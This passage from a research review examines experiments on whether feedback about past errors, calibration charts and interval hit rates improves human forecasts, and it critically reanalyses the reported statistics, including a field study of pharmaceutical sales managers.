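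Even with feedback, their Brier score was about 0.30, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Feedback improved their calibration but not their discrimination, because it lowered their confidence by about the same amount for easy and difficult countries.

### Telling people their own average error

Most of Niu's participants needed the same correction. In *Debiasing judgmental decisions by providing individual error pattern feedback*, Balla and Setzer tested feedback based on each person's own errors. They designed it as an alternative to correcting people's estimates automatically.

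The study's 97 students estimated the populations of countries, the lengths of rivers and the heights of mountains, using a map as a guide. These were general-knowledge questions rather than forecasts, but both require turning partial information into a number. For each question, the students gave a best estimate and a range they were 90% sure contained the answer.

After 15 questions, 51 of the students saw their mean percentage error, each of their answers beside the correct one, and whether each of their ranges had contained the correct answer. The other 46 saw an otherwise blank page inviting them to take a break. Everyone then answered 15 new questions. Balla and Setzer later repeated the experiment with 61 people, who estimated distances between cities, calories in foods and heights of buildings.

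| Share of people who improved | First experiment: feedback | First experiment: no feedback | Second experiment: feedback | Second experiment: no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias moved in the right direction | 82.4% | 54.3% | 90.6% | 62.1% |
| Average miss fell | 64.7% | 52.2% | 75.0% | 44.8% |

The results for bias are clear in both experiments, but they show only how many people's estimates moved in the right direction, not how much bias remained. Someone whose estimates were 30% too low before the feedback and 60% too high afterwards would count as moving in the right direction, although her bias had doubled in size.

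More than half of the people without feedback also moved in the right direction, probably because an extreme average over 15 questions is partly due to chance, and the average over the next 15 is likely to be less extreme. The effect of feedback is therefore the difference between the two groups, not the difference between 82.4% and an even chance.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Across both experiments, the average miss fell for 57 of the 83 people with feedback (69%) and 37 of the 75 without it (49%). The difference between the groups could easily be chance in the first experiment (p = 0.15), but it was larger and statistically significant in the second (p = 0.016). Together, these results are fairly good evidence that personal feedback can improve accuracy on this kind of task, at least over the next 15 questions.

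Balla and Setzer also tested whether people apply feedback selectively. A keen mountaineer, for example, should perhaps not adjust estimates about mountains for an average error that comes mostly from rivers. In the first experiment, 62.7% of the students with feedback corrected their bias most in the category where they had missed by the most, compared with 43.5% of those without it. The reported p-value of 0.045 appears to come from a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the expected direction. A two-sided test gives about 0.07. The second experiment found a similar difference, so selective use is plausible but not firmly established.

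The students' ranges were far too narrow at first. For 76 of the 97 students, fewer than half of their 90% ranges contained the answer. Among these students, 68.3% of those with feedback widened their ranges in the second half, compared with 34.3% of those without it. This doesn't show that the new ranges contained the answer more often, since a student could widen a range from 10% to 15% of her estimate and still miss the answer if the estimate was off by half.

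Balla and Setzer measured width by dividing each range by the estimate, which further complicates the result. If a student lowers an estimate from 200 to 100 but keeps a range 40 units wide, the relative width doubles from 20% to 40%. The second experiment found no significant effect on ranges, so the result for ranges needs more support than the one for bias.

### Why people correct too much

Eleven of the 51 students who received feedback in the first experiment moved their bias in the right direction without reducing their average miss. Balla and Setzer think these students probably overshot. Five of the eleven had been far off in one direction on populations and went past the right level after the feedback.

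One reason may be that percentage errors are awkward to use. If someone's estimates are 50% too high, they are 1.5 times the correct figures, so she should multiply her next estimate by two-thirds. If she halves it instead, it will be 25% too low. One student reported adding a zero to every river length after the feedback, which is the right correction only if the earlier estimates were 90% too low.

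The average error can also have the opposite sign from most of the errors. Suppose four of a person's answers are 40% too low and the fifth is 300% too high. Her mean percentage error is +28%, so correcting for it would mean lowering her estimates, even though four of the five were already too low. The median error is −40%. Balla and Setzer recommend trying the median for this reason, and collecting more than 15 errors before giving any feedback.

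People can overshoot even when the feedback is in simple units, because each error includes noise. Consider again the forecaster whose bias is +5 and whose errors have a standard deviation of 10. For simplicity, suppose that she forecasts a quantity that varies randomly around a fixed average, and that without feedback she would always give the same forecast, 5 units above that average. After each outcome, she changes her next forecast to offset a fraction g of her latest error:

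next forecast = last forecast − g × last error

Her bias shrinks by the fraction g every round, so after n rounds it is 5 × (1 − g)ⁿ. But she also copies a fraction g of the latest random movement into her next forecast. Once her original bias has gone, her mean squared error settles at

2 × 100 / (2 − g)

where 100 is the variance of the outcomes.

| Fraction of each error she corrects | Bias left after 5 rounds | Long-run mean squared error |
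|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.0 | 125 |
| 0.1 | +3.0 | 105 |
| 0.2 | +1.6 | 111 |
| 0.4 | +0.4 | 125 |
| 1 | 0 | 200 |

If she corrects each error in full, her bias disappears after one round, but her forecasts become much less accurate than if she had never corrected them. In this example, correcting more than 40% of each error does more harm than good. Correcting a smaller fraction removes the bias more slowly but adds less noise.

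She can do better by waiting and then making a single correction equal to her average error. If she waits for n forecasts, her mean squared error after the correction is 100 + 100/n. With four forecasts, this is the same as if she had made no correction. With 15, it falls to about 107.

The spread of the errors shows whether an average is reliable enough to act on. The errors of Ada, the sales forecaster from the first example, average +9 with a standard error of about 1.3, so she can safely subtract nearly all of that from her forecasts. Ben's average +3.5 with a standard error of about 5.2, so he should probably leave his forecasts alone until he has a longer record. Feedback that gave each of them only their average would encourage both to forecast lower.

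### What happens when people keep seeing their errors?

In *Forecast Error Information and Heterogeneous Expectations in Learning-to-Forecast Experiments*, Petersen (2014) studied how people respond to their forecast errors. Over about 100 rounds, groups of nine people forecast inflation and the output gap (the difference between an economy's output and its normal level) in a computer-simulated economy. Each group's median forecasts helped determine what happened next in its economy. Participants earned more for more accurate forecasts.

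Four groups saw their latest errors as numbers on the main screen. Five other groups had to open a separate screen and compare a line chart of their forecasts with one of the outcomes. After about 50 rounds, the economy restarted and everyone played again. The figures in the table are in hundredths of a percentage point, except for the response to errors.

| | Errors on main screen: first run | Errors on main screen: second run | Errors looked up: first run | Errors looked up: second run |
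|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average miss, inflation | 76 | 72 | 103 | 70 |
| Average miss, output gap | 224 | 236 | 364 | 296 |
| Response to each point of inflation error | 0.62 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Standard deviation of inflation | 48 | 78 | 106 | 74 |

At first, the people who saw their errors on the main screen forecast more accurately and reacted less strongly to each error. After forecasting inflation one point too high, they lowered their next forecast by 0.62 points on average. By the second run they were lowering it by 1.02 points, slightly more than the whole error. Inflation in their simulated economies also became more volatile.

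Petersen concludes that easy access to past errors helps beginners but leads them to overreact as they gain experience. The table only partly supports the second claim. Participants with easy access reacted more strongly in the second run, but their average errors barely changed. Their advantage shrank mainly because the other groups improved. For the output gap, it fell by 0.79 points, of which 0.68 came from improvement in the groups that had to look up their errors.

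How much a strong reaction to an error harms later forecasts also depends on what caused the error. In the simulation, shocks to the economy lasted for several rounds, so the latest error was more informative than it would be if outcomes were independent. But participants' reactions also affected the economy and could make it harder to forecast, a problem that someone forecasting rainfall would not have.

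The experiment shows that people don't necessarily learn to correct by the right amount through repetition. Participants were paid for accuracy and had about 100 rounds of practice, but they went from correcting too little to correcting slightly too much.

### Practising on past data

Forecasters can collect errors quickly by forecasting periods that have already ended, as long as they haven't seen the outcomes. Petropoulos and colleagues used this method, which they call rolling training, with 105 engineering students who had studied forecasting.

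The students worked with 16 real quarterly series, each seven years long. For eight series, they saw the first six years and forecast the seventh without help. For the other eight, they saw the first three years and forecast the fourth, then saw the actual figures and a bar chart of their four percentage errors. They did the same for the fifth and sixth years before forecasting the seventh. By then they had seen six years of data, just as they had for the unaided forecasts, so any difference had to come from the training.

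Petropoulos and colleagues showed half of the students signed errors, as bars that pointed down when a forecast was too high and up when it was too low. The other half saw only the size of each error. The students' average miss in the final year was 3.78% smaller with training than without it, taking the median across the series. This gain was statistically significant but much smaller than the 14% that De Baets and Harvey's students gained from seeing a crude statistical forecast, although the tasks differed in many ways.

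The experiment may understate the benefit of training. Every student first practised on four other series and saw error charts for them, and half of the students completed the training before making their unaided forecasts. Anything they learned about their general habits would have improved the unaided forecasts, which served as the comparison.

The gain was larger for noisy series (5.18%) and for the last two quarters of the final year (4.17%). Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that training helps most where unaided judgment is weakest. Training may not suit series in which a seasonal pattern develops only after the first few years, because a person who practises on the early years may learn to ignore that pattern.

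Students with training had more practice, saw the outcomes of their forecasts and received error charts. No group had the practice and outcomes without the charts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the charts themselves helped. The published results also cover only total error, so they don't show whether the students' bias fell, even when the feedback was about bias.

### Does it help to show the direction of errors?

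A forecaster can't tell from unsigned errors whether to forecast higher or lower. Petropoulos and colleagues think this may explain why Remus and colleagues found no benefit from performance feedback that gave only an average absolute percentage error. The table shows how much each kind of feedback reduced the average miss in the rolling-training experiment. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

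| Type of series | Signed errors | Unsigned errors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.89%* | 3.89% |
| No trend or season | 4.10% | 7.27%* |
| Trend only | 10.47% | 7.10% |
| Season only | 2.28% | −11.79% |
| Trend and season | 2.58% | 0.70% |
| Low noise | 1.77% | −1.99% |
| High noise | 5.71%* | 6.23% |

Petropoulos and colleagues conclude that feedback on signed errors is more effective than feedback on unsigned errors, but the overall figures differ by only one percentage point, and they report no direct test between the two. One gain can be statistically significant and the other not, even when the difference between them isn't significant. Feedback on unsigned errors did better on series with no trend or seasonality, where signed errors should make a consistent bias especially easy to correct.

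The largest difference is in the seasonal series, where students who saw unsigned errors did almost 12% worse after training, while those who saw signed errors did slightly better. One would expect this if the students' errors changed direction with the seasons, as in the ice-cream example. But the comparison rests on four series, and neither result is statistically significant.

The argument for signed feedback is stronger than the direct evidence for it. Whether feedback is signed also matters less when people see their forecasts beside the outcomes, because they can then work out the direction of their errors themselves.

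After training, the students in the Petropoulos experiment expected their forecasts to be less accurate, which looks like a healthy correction. But their confidence was also no longer related to their accuracy, whereas without training the more confident students had smaller errors. An organisation that gave more weight to confident forecasters would therefore have benefited only before the training.

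Students who rated themselves more expert made larger errors. Most students (76%) considered the training effective or very effective, but their opinion of it was at best moderately related to their forecasting accuracy. Participants' approval is therefore weak evidence that a feedback scheme works.

### Are charts better than numbers?

Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that their bar charts made the feedback more effective. A reader can see a bias at a glance when four bars fall on the same side of a line, but would have to examine four numbers to find it. Everyone who received feedback saw it as bars, so the experiment can't confirm that bars work better than numbers.

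Petersen's experiment comes closer to testing this. Beginners who could see their errors as numbers reacted less strongly to errors in their inflation forecasts than those who had to judge the gap between two lines on a chart. The numbers gave the exact size of each error, which the chart showed only roughly. They were also on the main screen, beside where people entered their forecasts, so convenience could explain some or all of the difference.

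In *The impact of presentation media on decision making*, Lim, O'Connor and Remus compared feedback presented as text with feedback presented as multimedia for 72 people using a decision support system. The comparison addresses how vivid feedback should be, but it doesn't show whether people learn more from a chart or a list of their errors.

Most other research on format concerns how to present the data people use to make a decision, not their past errors. In the first experiment in *Graphs versus tables* (1996), people forecast 44 series, half from graphs and half from tables. For series without a trend, their total error was somewhat higher with graphs. The experiment separated bias from inconsistency, which a good test of error feedback would also need to do.

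The type of chart can itself bias forecasts. In experiments described in City St George's' *New study suggests forecasting trends bar chart versus line graph biases judgement* (2023), people consistently forecast lower sales when they saw past sales as bars than when they saw them as lines or points. The effect remained when the researchers left the bars unshaded, though they had suspected that the shaded area was drawing forecasts down. A company that switched its sales reports from line graphs to bar charts might therefore lower its forecasts without any change in sales.

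Studies of decisions more generally don't clearly favor graphs or tables. *An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of Graphical and Tabular Data Presentations* found that people's decisions in a production scheduling task were equally costly with either format. Tables did better once the analysis reduced the erratic part of the decisions. *The Effects of Modes of Information Presentation on Decision-Making* (Montazemi and Wang, 1988) combined the results of 16 studies and found bar charts slightly better than tables for conveying precise information.

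The content of feedback has made a clearer difference than its format. In *Improving judgmental forecasts with judgmental bootstrapping and task feedback support* (O'Connor, Remus and Lim, 2005), people combined three components into a sales forecast. Feedback about the task improved their forecasts more than seeing the predictions of a formula fitted to their own past judgments. Seeing only the formula's predictions was no better than getting no help.

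The missing experiment would show one group its signed errors as bars and another group its signed errors as numbers, then measure bias and noise separately. Until someone runs it, forecasters can reasonably use both formats. Bars make it easy to notice when errors consistently fall in one direction, and forecasters need the numbers to work out how large the correction should be.

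## Does feedback improve probabilities and ranges?

Experts usually state AI timelines as probabilities or date ranges, so experiments on such forecasts are closer in form to AI timelines than experiments on sales or inflation figures. In most experiments on probabilities and ranges, people became less overconfident after seeing how often they had been right at each level of confidence. They seldom became better at telling which events would happen, and learning only the outcomes helped less reliably.

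### Reading a calibration chart

A forecaster who has made many probability forecasts can group them by probability and count how often the events in each group happened. A calibration chart plots the stated probabilities along the bottom and the share of events that happened up the side. If she is perfectly calibrated, her points lie on the diagonal. If she is overconfident, they form a flatter line, because events she gave 90% happen less often than that and events she gave 10% happen more often.

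Suppose she gave 50 events a 90% chance each, and 35 of them (70%) happened. Her result falls 20 percentage points below the diagonal, so to correct for this she would say 70% the next time she feels 90% sure. Her Brier score for those events was 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which she could have matched by saying 50% every time. If she had said 70%, her score would have been 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

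She needs a fairly long record before she makes this correction in full. If the 50 events were unrelated, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do this badly less than one time in 1,000. If she had given 90% to only ten events and seven had happened, her point would be in the same place. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that badly about 7% of the time, so she might lower her 90% only to 80%.

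### How quickly do people learn?

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 training sessions. In each session, participants answered 200 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and gave the probability that each of their answers was right. An experimenter then spent 5 to 10 minutes discussing each participant's calibration chart and scores with them. Participants' calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment, with only three sessions, had the same result.

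Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggest why people might learn so quickly. People are right more often when they feel surer, so they must have some sense of how much they know. They may mainly have trouble turning that feeling into a number. If so, one chart could be enough to teach someone to say 70% when she has the feeling she used to call 90%.

The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others, so the problem just described is probably not the only one. If it were, the correction should work on any subject. Another obstacle may be the hard–easy effect, the tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Someone who learns on hard questions to say 70% instead of 90% may do the same on easy ones, where 90% was right or even too low.

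In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992), people forecast real events. They predicted the winners of 55 college football games in each of four weekly sessions and said how confident they were. Before each of the last three sessions, they received one of four kinds of feedback:

- outcomes, which listed their forecasts beside the actual scores
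- calibration feedback
- feedback on discrimination, which Benson and Önkal call resolution
- "covariance" feedback, which splits the Brier score in a different way, into parts that include bias and scatter.

Only calibration feedback clearly helped. It improved calibration and reduced people's tendency to give probabilities that were too high, but the gain came in one step between the second and third sessions, so the first round of feedback had done little. Football fans may have needed two rounds because 55 games are too few for a precise calibration chart. If a fan spread her forecasts evenly over five levels of confidence, each point on the chart would be based on 11 games, and the share of correct forecasts would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. With 200 questions, the standard error would be about 7 points.

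Benson and Önkal found that outcome feedback had very little effect. People who received it did become less overconfident over the four weeks, but their Brier scores got worse. Everyone received some kind of feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing outcomes from that of four weeks' practice.

Participants who received any of the three kinds of performance feedback also began to round their probabilities, for example from 0.73 to 0.7. Those who received feedback on calibration or discrimination used fewer different probabilities as well. Participants may have simplified how they used the scale without thinking harder about football.

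Calibration feedback doesn't always work, as Sieck and Arkes found in their first two experiments on predicting jurors' opinions.

### Better calibration without better discrimination

A forecaster can become better calibrated without learning anything about the events. Suppose she says 80% for each of 100 events and 60 of them happen. Her Brier score is 0.28. If feedback teaches her to say 60%, her score improves to 0.24, but she still can't tell which events will happen. If she learned enough to pick out 50 events with a 90% chance and 50 with a 30% chance, and gave those probabilities, she would score 0.15.

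Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, tested whether the two skills need different training. They showed 100 slides of artworks to 84 students who knew little about art history. For each slide, the students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two periods. Half the slides were hard and half were easy.

The students then spent 45 minutes in one of three groups. In the first, an experimenter took a few minutes to explain each student's calibration chart and suggest improvements. The second group heard a lecture on the four art periods in the experiment. Stone and Opel call this environmental feedback, and others call it task properties feedback. The third group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides.

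The table shows each group's results before and after this period. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers, so a negative figure means underconfidence.

| | Calibration chart | Lecture | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard slides: overconfidence | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Hard slides: correct answers | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Hard slides: Brier score | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |
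| Easy slides: overconfidence | 4.2 → −2.2 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 4.9 → 2.3 |
| Easy slides: correct answers | 73% → 75% | 74% → 81% | 75% → 79% |
| Easy slides: Brier score | 0.187 → 0.176 | 0.177 → 0.152 | 0.175 → 0.153 |

The calibration charts made students less overconfident but no better at identifying the periods. The lecture made students better at identifying the periods but more overconfident. On hard slides, it greatly improved discrimination, and students' Brier scores improved significantly more than those of the group without training. On easy slides, the students who heard the lecture gave more correct answers, but their confidence rose even more. Stone and Opel suggest that the lecturer described the features of each period in such absolute terms that students expected to get nearly everything right.

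The students with calibration charts became less overconfident mainly by avoiding extreme answers. After training, most of their probabilities were between 30% and 70%, while the other groups' most frequent answers were 0% and 100%. The experimenter had advised them to avoid extremes where appropriate, so some of the effect may come from that advice and not the chart. They also became slightly underconfident on the easy slides, which would be expected if they had lowered their confidence regardless of difficulty. Their Brier scores improved on the hard slides, but not significantly more than those of the students without training.

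Some evidence contradicts such a clean division. Sharp and colleagues (1988) found that performance feedback improved discrimination but not calibration. Stone and Opel doubt this result because participants skipped more than a third of the questions, leaving few judgments to analyse. The feedback may also have led people to use more of the probability scale, which can raise the discrimination score even if they know no more than before.

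### When is it enough to see the outcomes?

A useful calibration chart requires a long record. Telling people the answer after each question would be simpler, but whether it works seems to depend partly on whether the questions are related.

Winman and Juslin (1993) asked people which of two causes of death was more common in Sweden. Participants were overconfident at first. Those who learned after each answer whether they were right had lost their overconfidence by the fourth of six blocks of questions, and it didn't return when the feedback stopped. Those without feedback stayed overconfident. Keren (1988) used unrelated general-knowledge questions and found that telling people the answers had no effect on their overconfidence.

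Subbotin (1996) found that when people judged which of two European capitals or countries was larger, feedback reduced their underconfidence on easy pairs but not their overconfidence on hard ones. Feedback had no effect on either when the questions were unrelated to each other.

Someone who keeps misjudging causes of death can conclude that she knows less about the subject than she thought. If her mistakes are on unrelated questions, such as one about a river and one about a composer, she may see only separate gaps in her knowledge. A calibration chart combines her 90% answers from all topics and shows how many were right, which may be why Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants improved on general-knowledge questions.

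Zakay (1992) found an exception. Outcome feedback reduced overconfidence on general-knowledge questions when people answered on a computer, but not on paper. This is weak evidence, because each group had only ten people and the difference was barely significant.

Two other results are harder to dismiss. Arkes and colleagues (1987) gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who saw the answers were, if anything, slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while those who didn't were overconfident. Stankov and Crawford (1997) found that feedback on a vocabulary test made people more overconfident. Stone and Opel think seeing outcomes helps when it gives people an accurate idea of how well they are doing. Finding out that five easy-looking questions were hard does this, but feedback that leaves people thinking they did better than they actually did does not.

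The pattern for related questions has weaknesses too. Keren tested people on the position of a gap in a shape, and Winman and Juslin tested them on which of two weights was heavier. The questions in each study were very similar, but feedback left people just as underconfident as before. Subbotin's hard questions were also related, but feedback did not reduce people's overconfidence on them. The best evidence that outcome feedback reduces overconfidence therefore comes from the questions about causes of death and from Niu's inflation experiments.

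### Forecasts with a common cause

In *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices*, Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995) asked 68 business students to forecast the prices of 34 Istanbul stocks once a week for four weeks. For each stock, students divided 100% probability among six outcomes, from a fall of more than 10% to a rise of more than 10%.

One group saw the latest prices. A second also saw each price change marked beside the probabilities they had given. A third saw all of this, their overall and calibration scores, and a comparison of their average probability for each outcome with how often it had happened.

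The table gives the median overall score in each group. The score adds the squared errors for all six outcomes, and lower is better.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest prices | 0.873 | 1.228 | 0.916 | 0.882 |
| Price changes beside forecasts | 0.914 | 1.229 | 0.889 | 0.891 |
| Performance feedback | 0.887 | 1.194 | 0.907 | 0.818 |
| Always one-sixth for each outcome | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

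Only the group with performance feedback improved significantly between the first and last weeks. In the first week, 12% of its members did better than they would have by giving every outcome the same probability, compared with 56% in the last week.

Önkal and Muradoğlu also report that all three groups became better calibrated. But their calibration score compares the average probability for each outcome with how often it happened across all the stocks. The score therefore depends heavily on whether the whole market moved as students expected. Someone who always gave every outcome a probability of one-sixth would have improved from 0.079 to 0.057 without learning anything. The group that saw only the latest prices improved by about the same amount, from a median of 0.061 to 0.035.

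Performance feedback also improved discrimination, contrary to Stone and Opel's result. On average, students in this group gave an outcome a probability 1.6 percentage points higher when it happened than when it didn't, and this gap grew to 3.2 points by the last week. The second group saw the same price changes but didn't improve, so the scores may have prompted students to pay closer attention. However, the gain is small, and discrimination is one of six measures that Önkal and Muradoğlu tested in each group.

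Stocks in the same market tend to rise and fall together, which limits what a forecaster can learn from her calibration. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) showed that a forecaster should always expect to be well calibrated if she learns every earlier outcome before making her next forecast. If she makes a set of similar forecasts without learning any outcomes in between, she should expect to be well calibrated only if she believes the events are independent.

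Suppose a forecaster predicts whether each of 40 companies will grow next year. She thinks a boom and a slump are equally likely, and that 90% of companies will grow in a boom and 50% in a slump. She is right to give each company a 70% chance, but the share that grows will be close to either 90% or 50%. Her calibration chart will make her look underconfident after a boom and overconfident after a slump. If she adjusts her next forecasts to fit either chart, she will make them worse. She needs results from many years, and more companies from the same year will not help much.

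Kadane and Lichtenstein speculate that the many findings of overconfidence are still sound, but suggest that training people to be calibrated may be a mistake. That suggestion seems too pessimistic for general-knowledge questions, where one surprising answer rarely makes other surprises more likely. Their argument matters much more for forecasts that all depend on the same economy or technology.

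### Do people learn to give better ranges?

According to *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2008), people's 90% ranges typically contain the true value only about half the time. Goodwin, Önkal-Atay and colleagues (*Feedback-labelling synergies in judgmental stock price forecasting*, 2004) tested whether people give better ranges after learning how often their earlier ones were right. In three weekly sessions, 59 business students gave 90% ranges for the prices of 30 Istanbul stocks. All of them saw the latest prices before the second and third sessions, and some also learned what percentage of their ranges had contained the actual price. Some students in each group knew the companies' names.

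| Feedback | Company names shown? | Hit rate, week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | No | 46.6% | 34.1% | 62.4% |
| Prices | Yes | 61.3% | 43.7% | 79.4% |
| Prices and hit rate | No | 53.6% | 57.8% | 84.5% |
| Prices and hit rate | Yes | 60.1% | 55.0% | 87.1% |

By the third week, the students who had learned their hit rates were hitting close to the target of 90%. The market must explain some of the change from week to week, since 70% of the stocks rose in the first week and only 13% in the second. But all the groups faced the same market, so the gap between them in the third week is good evidence that the feedback helped.

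Company names mainly helped the students who saw only prices. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that the names led students to consider a stock's whole history rather than just its latest price. Students who knew their hit rate may already have been doing this.

The same students also said whether each stock would rise and how sure they were. Goodwin and colleagues conclude that calibration feedback improved these probabilities too, but the groups' progress did not differ significantly. In the third week, both groups still scored slightly worse on average than they would have by saying 50% for every stock. Someone who knows little about stock prices can fix a 90% range by making it wider, but she can't do better than saying 50% unless she learns something about the stocks.

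Forecasters can raise their hit rate without improving their judgment by making every range wider. Suppose sales of a steady product vary with a standard deviation of 5 units and sales of an erratic one with a standard deviation of 20. If both are normally distributed around a known average, the right 90% ranges are about 16 and 66 units wide. A forecaster who can't tell the products apart could reach an overall hit rate of 90% by making both ranges 51 units wide. Her range for the steady product would be three times too wide, and her average range would be 51 units when 41 would be enough.

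Bolger and Önkal-Atay (2004), in *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, looked for this kind of hedging. Participants gave ranges for series that differed in noise, trend and chart scale, then received feedback and gave ranges for new series. They could also change the probability they attached to their ranges. Their ranges were too narrow at first and improved significantly after feedback. Bolger and Önkal-Atay found that participants had mostly learned to judge how noisy each series was, rather than simply switching to extremely wide ranges and very high probabilities. Judging noise is more useful than hedging because forecasters can then tell which ranges to widen.

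Most of this research involves students and short training sessions. *Developing expert political judgment* criticises earlier training studies for using students with little motivation to master the task, one-off tasks, and training that sometimes lasted only 10 to 15 minutes.

In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested a longer course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The commercial online course lasted three to four hours and included repeated tests and feedback on both ranges and true-or-false questions.

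The course teaches analysts to test a 90% range by comparing two bets. In the first, they win a prize if the true value falls within their range. In the second, they have a 90% chance of winning the same prize. If they prefer the second bet, they are less than 90% sure of their range and should widen it. The course also teaches them to start with an extremely wide range and narrow it, and to assume their answer is wrong and think of reasons why.

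Before and after the course, the analysts gave 90% ranges for the populations of 20 cities and judged 20 true-or-false statements comparing cities' populations. Their ranges were too narrow before the course and better calibrated afterwards. But the analysts had been underconfident about the true-or-false statements, and the course made them more underconfident. Analysts who improved more on one task didn't tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident in general and did not make them better at judging what they knew.

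Every analyst took the course, so practice may explain some of the change, although the researchers matched the two sets of questions. The result resembles the shift into underconfidence on Stone and Opel's easy slides. It also shows that the same person can be overconfident in ranges and underconfident in probabilities, and so needs separate feedback on each.

### Asking for ranges differently

People's ranges may be too narrow partly because of how researchers ask for them. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern, argues that people sensibly give up some accuracy to be more informative. Someone who expects to arrive for dinner at about 5:30 would rarely say "between 5 and 8", even if they needed a range that wide to be 90% sure. A reader objected that this habit doesn't excuse a narrow range when a researcher has specifically asked for 90%.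 But both sides could agree that people give the ranges they would normally give in conversation, in which case a different question might get a better answer.

One alternative is to ask for each end of the range separately. For an 80% range, the person gives one value that she is 90% sure is too low and another that she is 90% sure is too high. Mandelkern and his co-author cite a study in which 80% ranges contained the true value 39% of the time when people gave a range directly, and 57% when they gave the two ends separately. The two questions are logically equivalent, so the improvement comes entirely from the wording, but the ranges were still much too narrow.

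Another method, called SPIES (short for "subjective probability interval estimates"), doesn't ask for a range at all. The forecaster divides all the possible values into intervals and gives each one a probability, so that the total is 100%. The researcher then calculates the range. For example, someone estimating how long a repair will take might answer:

| Days | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 10 | 5% |
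| 10 to 20 | 30% |
| 20 to 30 | 40% |
| 30 to 40 | 20% |
| Over 40 | 5% |

Her 90% range is then 10 to 40 days. If asked for it directly, she might have said 15 to 30 because she hadn't thought about the less likely outcomes. Haran found that ranges calculated this way contained the true value more often than 90% ranges that people gave directly or ranges whose ends they estimated separately.

SPIES may raise the hit rate without making people better at judging their uncertainty. A person who puts a little probability in every interval will get a wider range when the intervals cover a wider span of values. The questioner can check for this by giving different people different intervals and comparing the resulting ranges.

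Changing the order of the questions appears to be less useful. People's ranges were no better calibrated when they gave the range before their best estimate, even though this order might be expected to stop the estimate from acting as an anchor that keeps the range too narrow.

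## Do the gains hold for people who forecast for real?

Most participants so far have been students or volunteers in short experiments. Professionals know their subject and have a stake in the result, but they have settled habits, and their employers may prefer one kind of error to another. Field studies of professionals are rarer than laboratory experiments, and few randomly assign people to different kinds of help. The best of them show that an hour of training can reduce overconfidence for most of a year. Feedback seems to change how professionals adjust a model's forecasts, but it is uncertain whether the adjusted forecasts are more accurate as a result.

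### Sales forecasters before and after a feedback session

Legerstee and Franses studied 21 managers at a large pharmaceutical company, each responsible for sales forecasts in a different country. Every month, the company's software produced a statistical forecast for each product, and the manager then entered a final figure. Part of the managers' bonus depended on their accuracy.

In earlier data, the managers often changed the software's forecasts, usually upwards, and their own forecasts were no more accurate than the software's. In August and September 2007, the company called them to headquarters, where they saw statistics on how they adjusted forecasts and how accurate they were, and learned more about how the statistical models worked.

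Legerstee and Franses compared 8,411 forecasts from the year or so before the session with 1,941 from the three months after it. The last two rows of the table give the managers' average miss minus the model's, so a negative figure means the managers did better.

| | Before | After | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts raised | 57.1% | 53.6% | 0.003 |
| Forecasts lowered | 42.6% | 44.8% | 0.040 |
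| Forecasts left alone | 0.3% | 1.6% | <0.001 |
| Average adjustment | +15.4% | +7.0% | 0.003 |
| Average size of adjustment, up or down | 27.5% | 20.2% | 0.008 |
| Extra miss compared with the model, in units | +9.7 | −69.9 | 0.066 |
| Extra miss compared with the model, as a share of sales | +1.8% | +0.2% | 0.289 |

The managers' behaviour clearly changed, although they still altered more than 98% of the forecasts. The change in accuracy is harder to judge. Legerstee and Franses conclude that accuracy improved substantially, mainly because of the improvement measured in units. But a two-sided test of that improvement gives a p-value of about 0.13, and products that sell in huge quantities dominate an average in units. Measured as a share of sales, the improvement could easily be due to chance. The published standard deviations imply a 95% range from about 7 percentage points better to 4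 points worse.

Even that range is probably too narrow, because it is calculated as if every forecast were independent. The later forecasts cover 647 products over only three months, and products in the same country tend to have good and bad months at the same time. It is safer to count managers, and 13 of the 21 improved relative to the model. If each had an even chance of improving, 13 or more would do so about 19% of the time.

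### What the before-and-after comparison leaves open

Every manager attended the session, so anything else that changed that autumn could explain the results. The later forecasts all come from October to December, while the earlier ones cover a full year, and some medicines sell differently in winter. If the statistical model was less accurate that quarter, the managers would seem to improve without forecasting any better. They also knew that headquarters had been studying their adjustments, which may have made them more careful. The company could have ruled out most of these explanations by inviting half the managers in September and the rest in January.

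Extreme habits also tend to become less extreme by chance. Before the session, one manager's adjustments averaged 106% of the model's forecast. Afterwards, no manager averaged more than 42%. A few very large adjustments in the first period, or even typing mistakes, could have produced this fall without any feedback.

The most encouraging result is that managers who made their adjustments smaller gained more accuracy, by roughly one percentage point for each point they cut from their average adjustment, holding two other changes in their habits constant. We would expect this if their main fault had been adjusting too much. But with only 21 managers, one or two extreme cases could account for much of this pattern too.

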